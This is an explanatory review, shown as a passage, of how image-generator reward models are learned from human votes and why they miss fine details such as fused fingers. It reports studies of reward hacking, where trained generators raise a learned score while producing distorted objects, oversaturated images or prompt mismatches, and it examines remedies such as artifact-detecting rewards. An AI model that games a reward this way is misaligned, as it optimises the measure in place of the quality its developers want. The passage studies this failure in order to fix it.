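# Reward models for fine visual detail when detailed labels are expensive

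## How an image reward is learned from votes, and what a vote leaves out

A reward model scores an image or a written answer, and developers train another model to raise that score. An image generator first learns to turn a text prompt into a picture from a huge set of captioned images. That set includes both good and bad pictures, so developers then use a reward model to shift the output toward the good ones. The reward model is usually trained on votes, in which a person compares two images made from the same prompt and picks the better one. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and produce text, go through a similar stage with answers in place of pictures.

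*Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) traces learning rewards from votes to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained Atari players and robotic agents on people's choices between pairs, and to 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues scaled up the method for the language model InstructGPT. Rewards for images, including ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS), followed in 2023.

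Votes are cheap, and almost anybody can give one, but they provide little information about small details. Someone who prefers a picture for its light and composition tells the developers almost nothing about the fingers. The number of fingers, the shapes of letters and the colour of one object are fine-grained attributes (small, local or specific properties). A generator trained heavily on a reward learned from votes can score well while getting these attributes wrong.

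### From votes to a trained generator

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection of 1.17 million judged pairs for a reward model of the same name. Annotators had to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs before they could start. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, weighing aesthetics, fit to the prompt and overall coherence in a single choice. A further batch came from users of the generator Midjourney, whose own picks served as votes. Of the annotated pairs, the team trained only on those where confidence in the verdict exceeded 95%. Average agreement was 76.5%, up from 59.9% in the previous version of the dataset, so people still often disagree about the same two pictures. Collections have since grown, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward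 fitted to about five million votes.

To get from votes to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each image a score r and sets the chance that a voter picks image A over image B at

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal the chance is 50%; a lead of 0.5 makes it 62%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The reward model itself is a neural network that takes in an image and its prompt and puts out r. Training adjusts the network until the recorded votes are as probable as possible, which means making this loss small on average:

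loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Nothing in the loss records why the winner won.

With the reward model in hand, a developer can simply generate many images per prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Changing the generator itself takes reinforcement learning, and a common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from language models. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model scores each. An image's group-relative advantage is its score measured against its own group:

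advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

An update then makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to flow-matching models, which now dominate image generation. One of its rewards was PickScore, a model fitted to votes on whole images.

Such a generator starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps. In the standard form of the method, every step gets the same score, the one given to the finished picture (Liu, He and Li, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, 2026). Several later variants divide credit more carefully among the steps, but they still don't identify which part of the picture earned the score.

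Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups whose scores barely vary, a side effect that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for language models. Four images with scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 get the same advantages as four with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 (about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34). So when a reward model gives images nearly equal scores, its small errors affect the generator's training as much as a real difference would.

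Most versions of this training also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used that penalty to remove the separate reward model altogether. Their starting point is that the best possible generator under "reward minus penalty" has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each output, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales. Turning the formula round gives the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry rule that extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

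loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ).

Here w and l are the preferred and rejected outputs, π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to that of the rejected one. Exact image probabilities are hard to compute for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, so Diffusion-DPO instead uses how accurately each model predicts the noise that the trainer mixed into each image. DPO is simpler to run, but it learns from the same votes, so it also misses whatever they leave out.

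Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality it stands for gets worse. Liu and colleagues also count a loss of variety as hacking in the Flow-GRPO experiments. When they trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, image quality held up but diversity collapsed. With the penalty, they found very little hacking on four automatic measures of quality. At least one of those measures, ImageReward, was learned from votes on whole images, so a flaw that voters miss could become more common without changing the ImageReward score.

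### Three kinds of label on one picture

A generator is given the prompt "a woman in a red coat holding a tennis racket" and returns a sharp, well-lit picture in which the coat is blue and the woman's left hand has six fingers, two of them fused.

A coarse label is one judgement on the whole output, such as an annotator's preference for one picture over another. An attribute score judges one named property of the whole image, without a location, such as 2 out of 5 for anatomy. A dense label ties the judgement to a place. For example, the annotator draws a box or a mask over the left hand, or marks points that software turns into a heatmap. Dense labels take by far the most work.

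*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes a dataset whose annotators first marked the flaws in each image with points. Each point stands for a disk with a radius of one twentieth of the image height. The annotators then picked out the words of the prompt that the image didn't match, and finally scored the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. Of the four scores, only the overall one resembles a vote.

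The same annotators kept separate heatmaps for two kinds of fault, and the picture of the woman has both. Her hand is an artifact, a visible flaw that is wrong whatever the prompt asked for, so a judge can spot it without reading the prompt. The blue coat is a prompt mismatch, which some researchers call misalignment. This is a difference between the image and what the prompt asked for, so a judge has to read the prompt to find it. A wrong count can be an artifact, such as six fingers on a woman's hand, or a mismatch, such as three dogs where the prompt asked for two. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) sorts artifacts further into wrong counts of small repeated parts such as fingers, teeth or wheels; single parts with a malformed shape; bodies with extra limbs or impossible arrangements; and scenes with impossible shadows or unreadable text.

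These faults remain common, especially in images of people and hands. For *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 people judged 600 images from Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. By majority verdict, only 18 images of people and hands were free of defects, compared with 136 images of objects and scenes. The generators also had different faults. Midjourney's images tended to look realistic but often had local defects (72 images). Imagen had the most defect-free images, nearly 70, but participants found half of its images wrong as a whole, often because they looked like computer graphics. Someone choosing between a Midjourney image and an Imagen image would have to weigh a bad detail against an unrealistic overall look in a single vote.

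### A worked example

How much does a vote reveal about a hand? The numbers in this illustration are invented, but the arithmetic is general.

Suppose that a good hand, compared with a bad one, is worth 0.5 on the logistic scale. If two images differ in the hand and in nothing else, the one with the better hand wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of votes. Real pairs differ in light, colour, faces, background and much more. Let all of that together add a random amount to the score difference, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The better hand's share of votes is now the average of σ(0.5 + d) over all values of d, and it comes to 57.5%. (Ma and colleagues average the logistic function over a bell curve in much the same way, to allow for uncertainty in HPSv3's scores.)

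If hands made no difference, the share of wins among n votes would vary around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n. Detecting the effect of hands at two standard errors above chance therefore takes 1/(p − 0.5)² votes, where p is the true share of wins.

| Situation | Share won by the better hand | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| The images differ only in the hand | 62.2% | about 67 |
| The images differ in everything else too | 57.5% | about 177 |
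| As above, but only one pair in 20 differs in the hand | 57.5% of those pairs | about 3,500 |

Each of these votes has to come from a new pair. Asking more people about the same pair has limited benefit. Even with enough voters to settle every pair beyond doubt, the image with the better hand would still lose in 40% of pairs, because the rest of the picture outweighs the hand in those cases, and the test would still need about 100 pairs. A rule that keeps only confident verdicts would also discard the most direct evidence about hands, which is a pair of images that differ only in the hand, because voters would split 62 to 38 on it.

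The weakness carries over to the generator's training. Suppose the reward model has exactly the right values, half the images in a group have a good hand, and the images differ in other ways as much as the pairs did. The hand then accounts for about 3% of the variance in score within the group. Training still favors good hands, but other differences between the images determine nearly all of each image's advantage.

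### Four causes of failure

The example covers one cause, dilution, in which the votes contain evidence about hands but other differences between the images outweigh it. Pairs in which both hands are bad make this worse, since a vote only compares one image with the other. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2, a large public collection of votes, in which the preferred image still has obvious local artifacts. Such a vote may be a sound choice between two images and still contain no information about what a proper hand looks like.

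More votes can overcome dilution, and for hands the number needed looks attainable. If one pair in 20 differs in the hands, HPSv3's 1.17 million pairs would include about 58,000 such pairs, hundreds of times as many as the example requires. A flaw that shows up in one pair in 10,000, such as a racket with a bent frame, would need about 1.8 million votes. Both requirements are lower bounds, because learning to recognise a bad hand from pixels is much harder than finding out that good hands win more often. Still, if reward models trained on a million votes miss bad hands, dilution is unlikely to be the only reason.

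Another cause is that attributes vary together. A stronger generator tends to draw better hands and also produce finer texture and better light, so in many pairs the image with better hands is also the more polished one. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, point out that the two images in a pair often differ in style, artifacts and correctness together, which lets a reward model predict the votes well from aesthetics alone. Training on such a reward can lead a generator to ignore the prompt. One that they trained on HPSv3 returned a photorealistic portrait on a black background when prompted for a flat vector logo on a white one. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists brightness, contrast and saturation among the surface features that a generator can exploit in this way.

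*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how the attributes vary together. More than 40 raters compared pairs of images from 14 open models, judging each pair on six separate attributes as well as overall quality. Overall ratings correlated strongly with aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition and style, and less with the presence of the requested objects. So people do care about anatomy when they vote, but if a model is trained only on the overall verdict, several correlated attributes could explain that verdict. The raters were AI researchers, and each pair had a single rater, though a check against college students gave similar answers.

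In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove that training a simplified, linear version of DPO generally puts weight on features that merely accompany quality, even with unlimited data. One cause is imbalance, where winners have more of the accompanying feature on average. The other is leakage, where the feature correlates with real quality and picks up some of the weight that quality should have had. Both depend on the distribution of pairs, so more pairs from the same source don't remove them.

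Enough votes will still separate hand quality from polish if the votes follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly and the model's features record hand quality without error, because the two effects then cancel. In that case, correlation only increases the number of votes needed, to about five times as many at a correlation of 0.9. If the features measure hands badly, more votes won't fix the problem, because the model uses polish as a substitute and gives it the weight that belongs to hand quality. Moya and colleagues also assume that the accompanying feature has no effect of its own on people's choices, and their experiments with large models use text. People voting on images, however, like polish for its own sake. A reward model that favors polish therefore reproduces their votes correctly, but it does damage later, when the generator increases polish by sacrificing hand quality.

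The remedy is to add training pairs that break the correlation. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested this on a language model in *Selective Tie Learning*. The safer of two answers usually had more emojis in training but fewer at test time. The researchers added ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in their emojis. At test time, the model chose correctly 59.3% of the time with 500 randomly drawn ties, and 68.4% of the time with the 500 ties on which it had wrongly shown the strongest preference. For hands, the natural counterpart is a matched pair, two training examples made to differ in one chosen respect and little else.

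A reward model turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and computes its score from them. Sometimes the features don't capture a defect at all. If a good hand and a bad hand produce the same numbers, they get the same score, no matter how many votes are collected. The small size of hands is enough to make this likely. *HandEval* (2025) notes that hands usually fill a small part of the picture and that quality measures built for whole images are poor at assessing them. PickScore builds on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and CLIP models commonly shrink their input to 224 pixels a side. At that size, a hand 80 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel picture shrinks to about 17 pixels, or about three pixels per finger.

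Su and colleagues tested what several reward models can detect in an image. They gave each model an image with two captions, one true and one false, and checked which caption scored higher. Random guessing would pick the true caption 50% of the time.

| Model | Predicting human votes | Position of objects (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) | Counting (CountBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 82.6% |
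| ImageReward | 65.1% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 79.9% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no training on votes | 56.6% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 85.9% |

The four older models in the table score at chance on position and barely above it on one of the two counting tests. HPSv3 does better but falls short of the plain VLM on position and on the harder counting test, and Su and colleagues conclude that training on votes weakened abilities the VLM already had. They treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's base model, but Ma and colleagues name its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, so part of the gap may come from the difference between the two Qwen models. A controlled run still supports the conclusion: when Su and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on a public set of votes, its visual accuracy also dropped, and updating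 fewer of its weights prevented only a little of the loss.

All these tests concern prompt mismatches, so a model could pass them all and still miss a fused finger. The evidence on artifacts is thinner but points the same way. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports distorted structures under every reward it tried. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that general-purpose multimodal models were weak at judging anatomy, even in simple renderings of a body with its joints bent the wrong way, though the models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Votes can in principle improve the features too, since developers often train the whole network and not just its last layer. But then the same weak signal has to teach the network both to represent hands accurately and to score them.

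The last cause arises during the generator's training, which moves it toward images unlike any that people voted on. A reward model can be accurate on the images in its dataset and wrong about others, and training a generator for higher scores tends to move it toward images that the reward model overrates. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observed this pattern more generally. When they optimised a learned reward that relied on the wrong features, the trained system moved outside the reward's training data, into cases where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

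The KL penalty exists partly for this reason. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as keeping the model near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. It limits the drift but slows training, and Liu and colleagues found that their Flow-GRPO runs could reach the same high reward with it if they trained for longer. It does little to improve hands, though, because it keeps the generator close to a starting model that already draws them badly. Developers can also update the reward model with new votes on the generator's current images, but they have to pay for voting again with each new batch.

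## Existing rewards that let distorted objects through

In January 2026, Yunqi Hong and three colleagues trained a small image generator against several widely used rewards, and distorted or duplicated objects appeared in its pictures every time. The generator, Janus-Pro-1B, has about a billion parameters and produces an image patch by patch, much as a language model produces text. Their paper, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, also tests whether such rewards can tell a clean image from a flawed one, and proposes a lightweight extra reward for doing so.

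### One generator, four rewards

HPS, a fine-tuned CLIP model, represents the rewards that developers learn from votes.

Grounding DINO is an object detector. It takes an image and the name of an object, and returns a box and a confidence for each thing it recognises as that object. *T2I-R1* (2025), the source of the team's training prompts, describes how to turn such a detector into a reward:

- If the prompt only names objects, the reward is the share of them that the detector finds.
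- If the prompt gives numbers, the reward is the share of objects with the right count.
- If the prompt gives a position, the reward is 0.6 times a position score plus 0.4 times the share of objects found. The position score is 1 when the objects are far enough apart in the right direction, and 0 when the direction is wrong.

The reward depends on an object's shape only insofar as it affects whether the detector recognises the object. For the test prompt "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", a racket with a twisted frame can earn the full reward if the detector still recognises it. A second racket growing out of the first doesn't lower the reward, because the prompt doesn't specify how many rackets to show.

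ORM (output reward model) is a VLM fine-tuned to answer yes when an image matches the whole prompt and no otherwise. The reward is the probability of yes divided by the combined probability of yes and no. The fourth set-up used HPS and the detector together.

The team planned each run for about 3,000 steps and tracked eight scores. Mostly, the scores closest to the training reward rose. Training on HPS raised HPS and Aesthetic Score, a separate predictor of visual appeal, but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Shortly after step 1,200 of that run, the scores began to collapse. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the score used for training but lowered HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA, a measure of technical image quality. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, three other automatic judges, did not rise consistently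 under any reward.

Hong and colleagues describe pictures with vivid colours, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds after training on HPS, which often made them look unreal. The detector and ORM led to simpler, flatter scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety. Pictures from the combined reward were still oversaturated. Malformed objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies appeared under all four rewards. The examples include a human body with a bear's head.

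The team didn't count these artifacts or show example images from the untrained generator, so it is hard to tell whether training made the objects worse or merely failed to improve them. For Janus-Pro-1B, it seems more likely that training merely failed to improve them. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world, GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Training with any of the four rewards raised all three ratings. The larger Janus-Pro-7B is a clearer case of reward hacking. Training it on HPS raised the aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653, but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416.

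*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in FLUX.1-dev, a generator from another family. When trained on HPSv2, the model produced severely oversaturated images from about step 160. Its counting score on GenEval, a benchmark of simple prompts about objects, fell from 71.6% to 62.8%. Yet its PickScore, ImageReward and Aesthetic Score all rose, so anyone checking only those three would have seen an improvement.

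### Clean and flawed images from the same prompt

To test the rewards directly, Hong and colleagues put together 202 human-labelled pairs of images. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, and only one has artifacts. A reward gets 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the flawed image higher. Guessing would earn 0.5 on average.

| Reward | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
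|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (technical quality) | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward (the team's own) | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

With 202 pairs, the standard error of accuracy for random guessing is about 0.035, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA were more than two standard errors below chance. Perhaps the flawed images were more elaborate, which would leave more room for errors and might also make the images look more appealing.

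The detector, ORM and UnifiedReward instead failed by giving many pairs identical scores. The detector did this for 143 of the 202 pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher 74% to 78% of the time. This suggests that such rewards seldom push a generator toward artifacts or away from them.

These pairs are not matched, because two images from one prompt can differ in almost everything besides the artifacts. HPS may have failed because its features don't capture the artifacts or because light, colour and composition outweighed them, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. The detector's ties are easier to interpret, since the artifact made no difference to the score.

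### How a gap of 0.007 becomes a full-sized update

One of the published pairs comes from the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair".

| Image | HPS | Grounding DINO | ORM | ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.3293 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7549 |
| Flawed | 0.3362 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2689 |

HPS is higher for the flawed image, by 0.0069. Suppose that these two images make up a whole group in GRPO and that HPS is the reward. Their mean is 0.33275. Each score lies 0.00345 from the mean, and that distance is also the group's standard deviation. The advantages are therefore

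clean image: (0.3293 − 0.33275) / 0.00345 = −1

flawed image: (0.3362 − 0.33275) / 0.00345 = +1.

A gap a hundred times as large would give the same two numbers. Adding the detector to the reward doesn't help, because the detector scores both images 0.4 and equal scores cancel when the trainer subtracts the mean. The advantage still comes entirely from HPS, and training makes the flawed image more likely. This may be partly why combining the two rewards didn't remove the artifacts.

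Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage and regard it as a root cause of reward hacking. The effect is strongest when the scores in a group of eight images lie close together, because the generator then learns mostly from noise and bias in the reward model. They note that HPSv2's scores clustered more tightly than UnifiedReward's, and that training on HPSv2 also went wrong sooner.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the scale of a reward is arbitrary. Multiplying every HPS score by 100 would turn the gap of 0.0069 into 0.69 without changing HPS's accuracy. A gap is too small to trust only if it is small compared with the reward model's usual errors. For HPS and artifacts, the count of 108 right and 94 wrong is better evidence that the gap is too small to trust.

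Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with win rates. A VLM compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight there are 28 comparisons, and an image that wins five of its seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. Pref-GRPO then normalises the win rates as usual. Computing the rewards takes seven seconds per training step, up from three.

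Pref-GRPO raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 61.3% to 69.5% on UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark of 600 prompts, while training on UnifiedReward's scores raised it to 63.6%. The images also kept their natural look, whereas training on UnifiedReward made them steadily darker. But UniGenBench checks whether an image fits its prompt, so the gain is weak evidence that the images have fewer artifacts.

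Pref-GRPO changes both the form of the reward and the model that provides it. A control run kept UnifiedReward but converted its scores into win rates. This largely removed the drift toward dark images but raised the UniGenBench score only from 63.6% to 64.3%. Most of the benchmark gain therefore seems to come from the new judge, which compares two images side by side.

Win rates also probably don't stop small gaps from being amplified. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53, however similar the images are. For the shoes and the chair, a judge that agreed with HPS would produce win rates of 0 and 1, which give the same advantages of −1 and +1. Win rates do limit the influence of an outlier. An image that scores far above seven nearly equal ones has an advantage of about 2.65 under ordinary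 scoring, but at most 1.53 under a consistent ranking. This could explain why the control run was more stable, if the images that exploit a quirk of the reward model tend to be such outliers.

A simpler option is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. *GARDO* (2025) reports that this also reduces reward hacking in image generators, and criticises Pref-GRPO's comparisons for needing too much compute. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that both quality and variety improved in a similar experiment on language models with a Bradley-Terry style reward. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests filtering out prompts whose images all get similar scores. Without the division, the advantages in the example shrink to about −0.003 and +0.003, so the pair has far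 less influence than one with a wide gap. But the advantages still have the wrong sign, and correcting that requires a reward that responds to the artifact.

### A question tuned on 200 images

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' attempt at such a reward. It puts a yes/no question about artifacts to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM whose weights stay frozen. If p_yes and p_no are the probabilities of the two answers, the reward is

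R = 1 / (1 + e^(log p_yes − log p_no)) = p_no / (p_yes + p_no).

If the VLM gives yes a probability of 0.6 and no a probability of 0.2, for example, the reward is 0.25.

The team labelled about 200 generated images as clean or flawed, and used them only to improve the wording of the question, a technique called automatic prompt optimization. The starting question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" A program runs the question on the labelled images and collects the ones the VLM misclassifies. From samples of these errors, a language model generates possible reasons the wording failed and writes new versions. The program then scores each version by how much probability the VLM assigns to the correct labels, keeps the best few, and repeats the process with them.

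One optimized version directs the VLM to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects, blending errors and other anomalies that affect realism, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. It doesn't mention fingers, limbs or the shapes of particular objects.

ArtifactReward chose correctly in 161 of the 202 pairs (an accuracy of 0.80). Hong and colleagues don't state in the paper or its supplement whether the 200 tuning images overlap with the test pairs. If they do, the accuracy is probably too high, though a question a few sentences long can't store information about many images. They also don't report the accuracy with the starting question, so it is unclear how much the 200 labels helped. The frozen VLM might have done nearly as well without them.

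The next test added ArtifactReward to each training reward. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE for Janus-Pro-1B, without and then with ArtifactReward. The last row uses the reward from *T2I-R1*, a larger mix that includes HPS and the detector.

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.296 → 0.300 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 |
| Detector | 0.291 → 0.315 | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 |
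| ORM | 0.321 → 0.334 | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 → 0.334 | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 |
| *T2I-R1* mix | 0.337 → 0.344 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 |

Realism improved in every row. Aesthetics fell in the three rows that include HPS, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. The scales of the rewards may also matter. For the shoes and the chair, the gap between the two ArtifactReward scores is about 70 times the gap in HPS. *T2I-R1* combines its rewards in a plain average, where ArtifactReward would almost entirely determine the result for that pair.

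GPT-4o's ratings are imperfect evidence that the objects are better shaped. Parthasarathy and colleagues found GPT-4o weak at judging anatomy, and some of the gain in realism may come from more natural colours. EvalAlign, a benchmark whose judge model learned from human annotations, gives some independent support. On its measure of faithfulness to reality, Janus-Pro-1B scored 0.764 before reward training, 0.757 after training on HPS, and 0.930 after training on HPS and ArtifactReward together. Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators.

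Janus-Pro is also small and dates from early 2025. It scored 61.4% on UniGenBench, against 92.5% for GPT-4o's image generation. Newer generators still have the problem. *MagicMirror* (2025) found significant artifacts even in images from GPT-image-1, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* added checks against known hacks, such as garbled text that no prompt requested. But the artifacts from newer generators are probably subtler, and a VLM that can spot a person merged with a bear may still miss a sixth finger.

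### Penalties for detail, rewards for false quality

Rewards can also go wrong by marking down good images. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that this happens to richly detailed pictures when the reward derives from CLIP or from BLIP, a similar model. CLIP measures how closely an image resembles a text, and a short prompt describes only a little of what a rich picture contains. In terms of information, they approximate the score as

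score ≈ I(image; text) / √( I(text) × I(image) ),

where I(image; text) is the information that the two have in common. To take invented numbers, let the prompt carry 10 units of information and a plain image 16, with 8 in common. The score is 8/√160, or 0.63. A richer image with 25 units, 9 of them in common with the prompt, gets 9/√250, or 0.57, even though it covers more of the prompt.

The team gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo both short prompts and longer versions written by a language model. Images from the longer prompts had lower average scores on CLIP (0.326 against 0.340) and ImageReward (0.914 against 0.955). PickScore and HPS barely changed, with HPS at 0.276 for the longer prompts and 0.277 for the short ones.

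The evidence on rewards learned from votes is therefore mixed. In another test, PickScore ranked a detailed image above an ordinary one 75% of the time, and HPSv2 did so 72% of the time. Ba and colleagues count the rest as errors, but they decided themselves that the detailed images should rank highest, without holding a vote. A lower score may even be correct where the extra detail departs from the prompt. Still, people do seem to like the detail. When the team trained the generator on a new reward that doesn't penalise it, ten annotators preferred the new images to the untrained generator's in 71% of comparisons.

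The opposite error, giving a damaged image a high score, is easier to demonstrate in super-resolution, where a model enlarges a small image and fills in plausible detail. Researchers can shrink a photograph, have the model enlarge it, and compare the result with the original. *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained three such models to score higher on CLIP-IQA, which rates the whole image's quality with a single number.

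CLIP-IQA rose for all three models on all four test sets. Three other quality measures (MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE) fell every time, and the enlarged images had local artifacts and a "painterly" look. MANIQA did worse than chance on Hong and colleagues' pairs, so the decline in such measures is not conclusive. LPIPS, which measures how different an image looks from the original, is better evidence. It got worse for all three models on both test sets where the team reports it. The changes were modest. On one of these sets, DiT4SR's CLIP-IQA rose from 0.550 to 0.596 and its LPIPS from 0.319 to 0.332.

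These runs are also evidence against the illusory advantage being the main cause of reward hacking. The team used REFL, which adjusts the generator directly along the gradient of the reward and has no groups or standard deviations. When they repeated the training of DiT4SR with DPO and with GRPO, quality suffered in much the same way. Dividing by a small standard deviation may speed up reward hacking, but reward hacking can happen without it.

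Liu, Fan and colleagues replaced CLIP-IQA with a reward model that also locates defects. To train it without manual labels, they made 30,000 images by pasting regions of enlarged images into the original photographs. Software then compared each result with its original and mapped the damage. The reward model learned to predict this map and use it in its overall score. With the new reward, all three other quality measures rose above their starting values, and LPIPS also improved.

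The more sensitive reward made training unstable, so the team started with plain CLIP-IQA and introduced the new model in stages. On one test set, DiT4SR's MUSIQ score was 71.83 before any of this training, 71.98 after training without the stages, and 73.46 after training with them. The damage maps require an original photograph, so they can't be made for pictures generated from a text prompt.

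## Five million votes, with checklists added

Collecting more votes is the obvious answer to dilution, and Arena, which runs a public leaderboard for image generators, has more votes than almost anyone. Its users enter a prompt, see two images from unnamed generators and pick the better one. In October 2026, Yuanhao Ban and colleagues at Arena and the University of California, Los Angeles published *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, which describes a reward model fitted to about five million of these votes. The votes run from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators.

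Five million votes is well above the 1.8 million needed in the earlier worked example for a flaw that appears in one pair in 10,000. If a generator trained on this reward still misses details, dilution is probably not the only cause.

### Training on votes alone

The reward model is Qwen3.6-27B, a VLM with 27 billion parameters, plus one extra layer that outputs a Bradley-Terry score. The Arena team first removed careless voters and poor prompts. During training they slightly shifted the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of every image and added faint noise, so the model would depend less on these surface features.

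They then used the reward to train FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from real users. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the trained generator's images with the untrained generator's on 1,000 other prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. A win rate of 0.5 means no overall change. They checked each run at five points and reported the best of the five.

With the Arena reward alone, the best win rate was 0.507 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.533). With PickScore alone, it was 0.461. In both runs the reward kept rising while quality soon levelled off and then fell. Both trained generators lost more than half of the comparisons on fit to the prompt, and lost more as training went on. On aesthetics, the generator trained on the Arena reward matched or beat the untrained one throughout training. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the order of the two rewards reversed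 (0.417 for Arena and 0.517 for PickScore), but neither gave a clear improvement.

Researchers call this pattern over-optimization. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues described it for language models in 2023. Past a certain point, raising a learned reward lowers the score from a "gold" reward model that stands in for true quality. Members of Arena's group had also seen it in a smaller image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained that generator on HPSv3 alone. Its HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but a measure of fit to the prompt fell by about 14%. After training on a combination of four rewards learned from human preferences, the generator won only 38.2% of comparisons with the original version.

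The same paper compares 11 commercial generators on 310 long, difficult prompts. The rank correlation between their order on Arena's leaderboard and their order on fit to the prompt is about 0.64, so Arena's votes contain a fair amount of information about fit. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of the 11 on fit. Ban, Xie and their co-authors overstate their result when they conclude that a high rank fails to predict faithfulness. But a generator trained against a score learned from those votes can raise that score by improving aesthetics while leaving out requested content.

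### A checklist for every prompt

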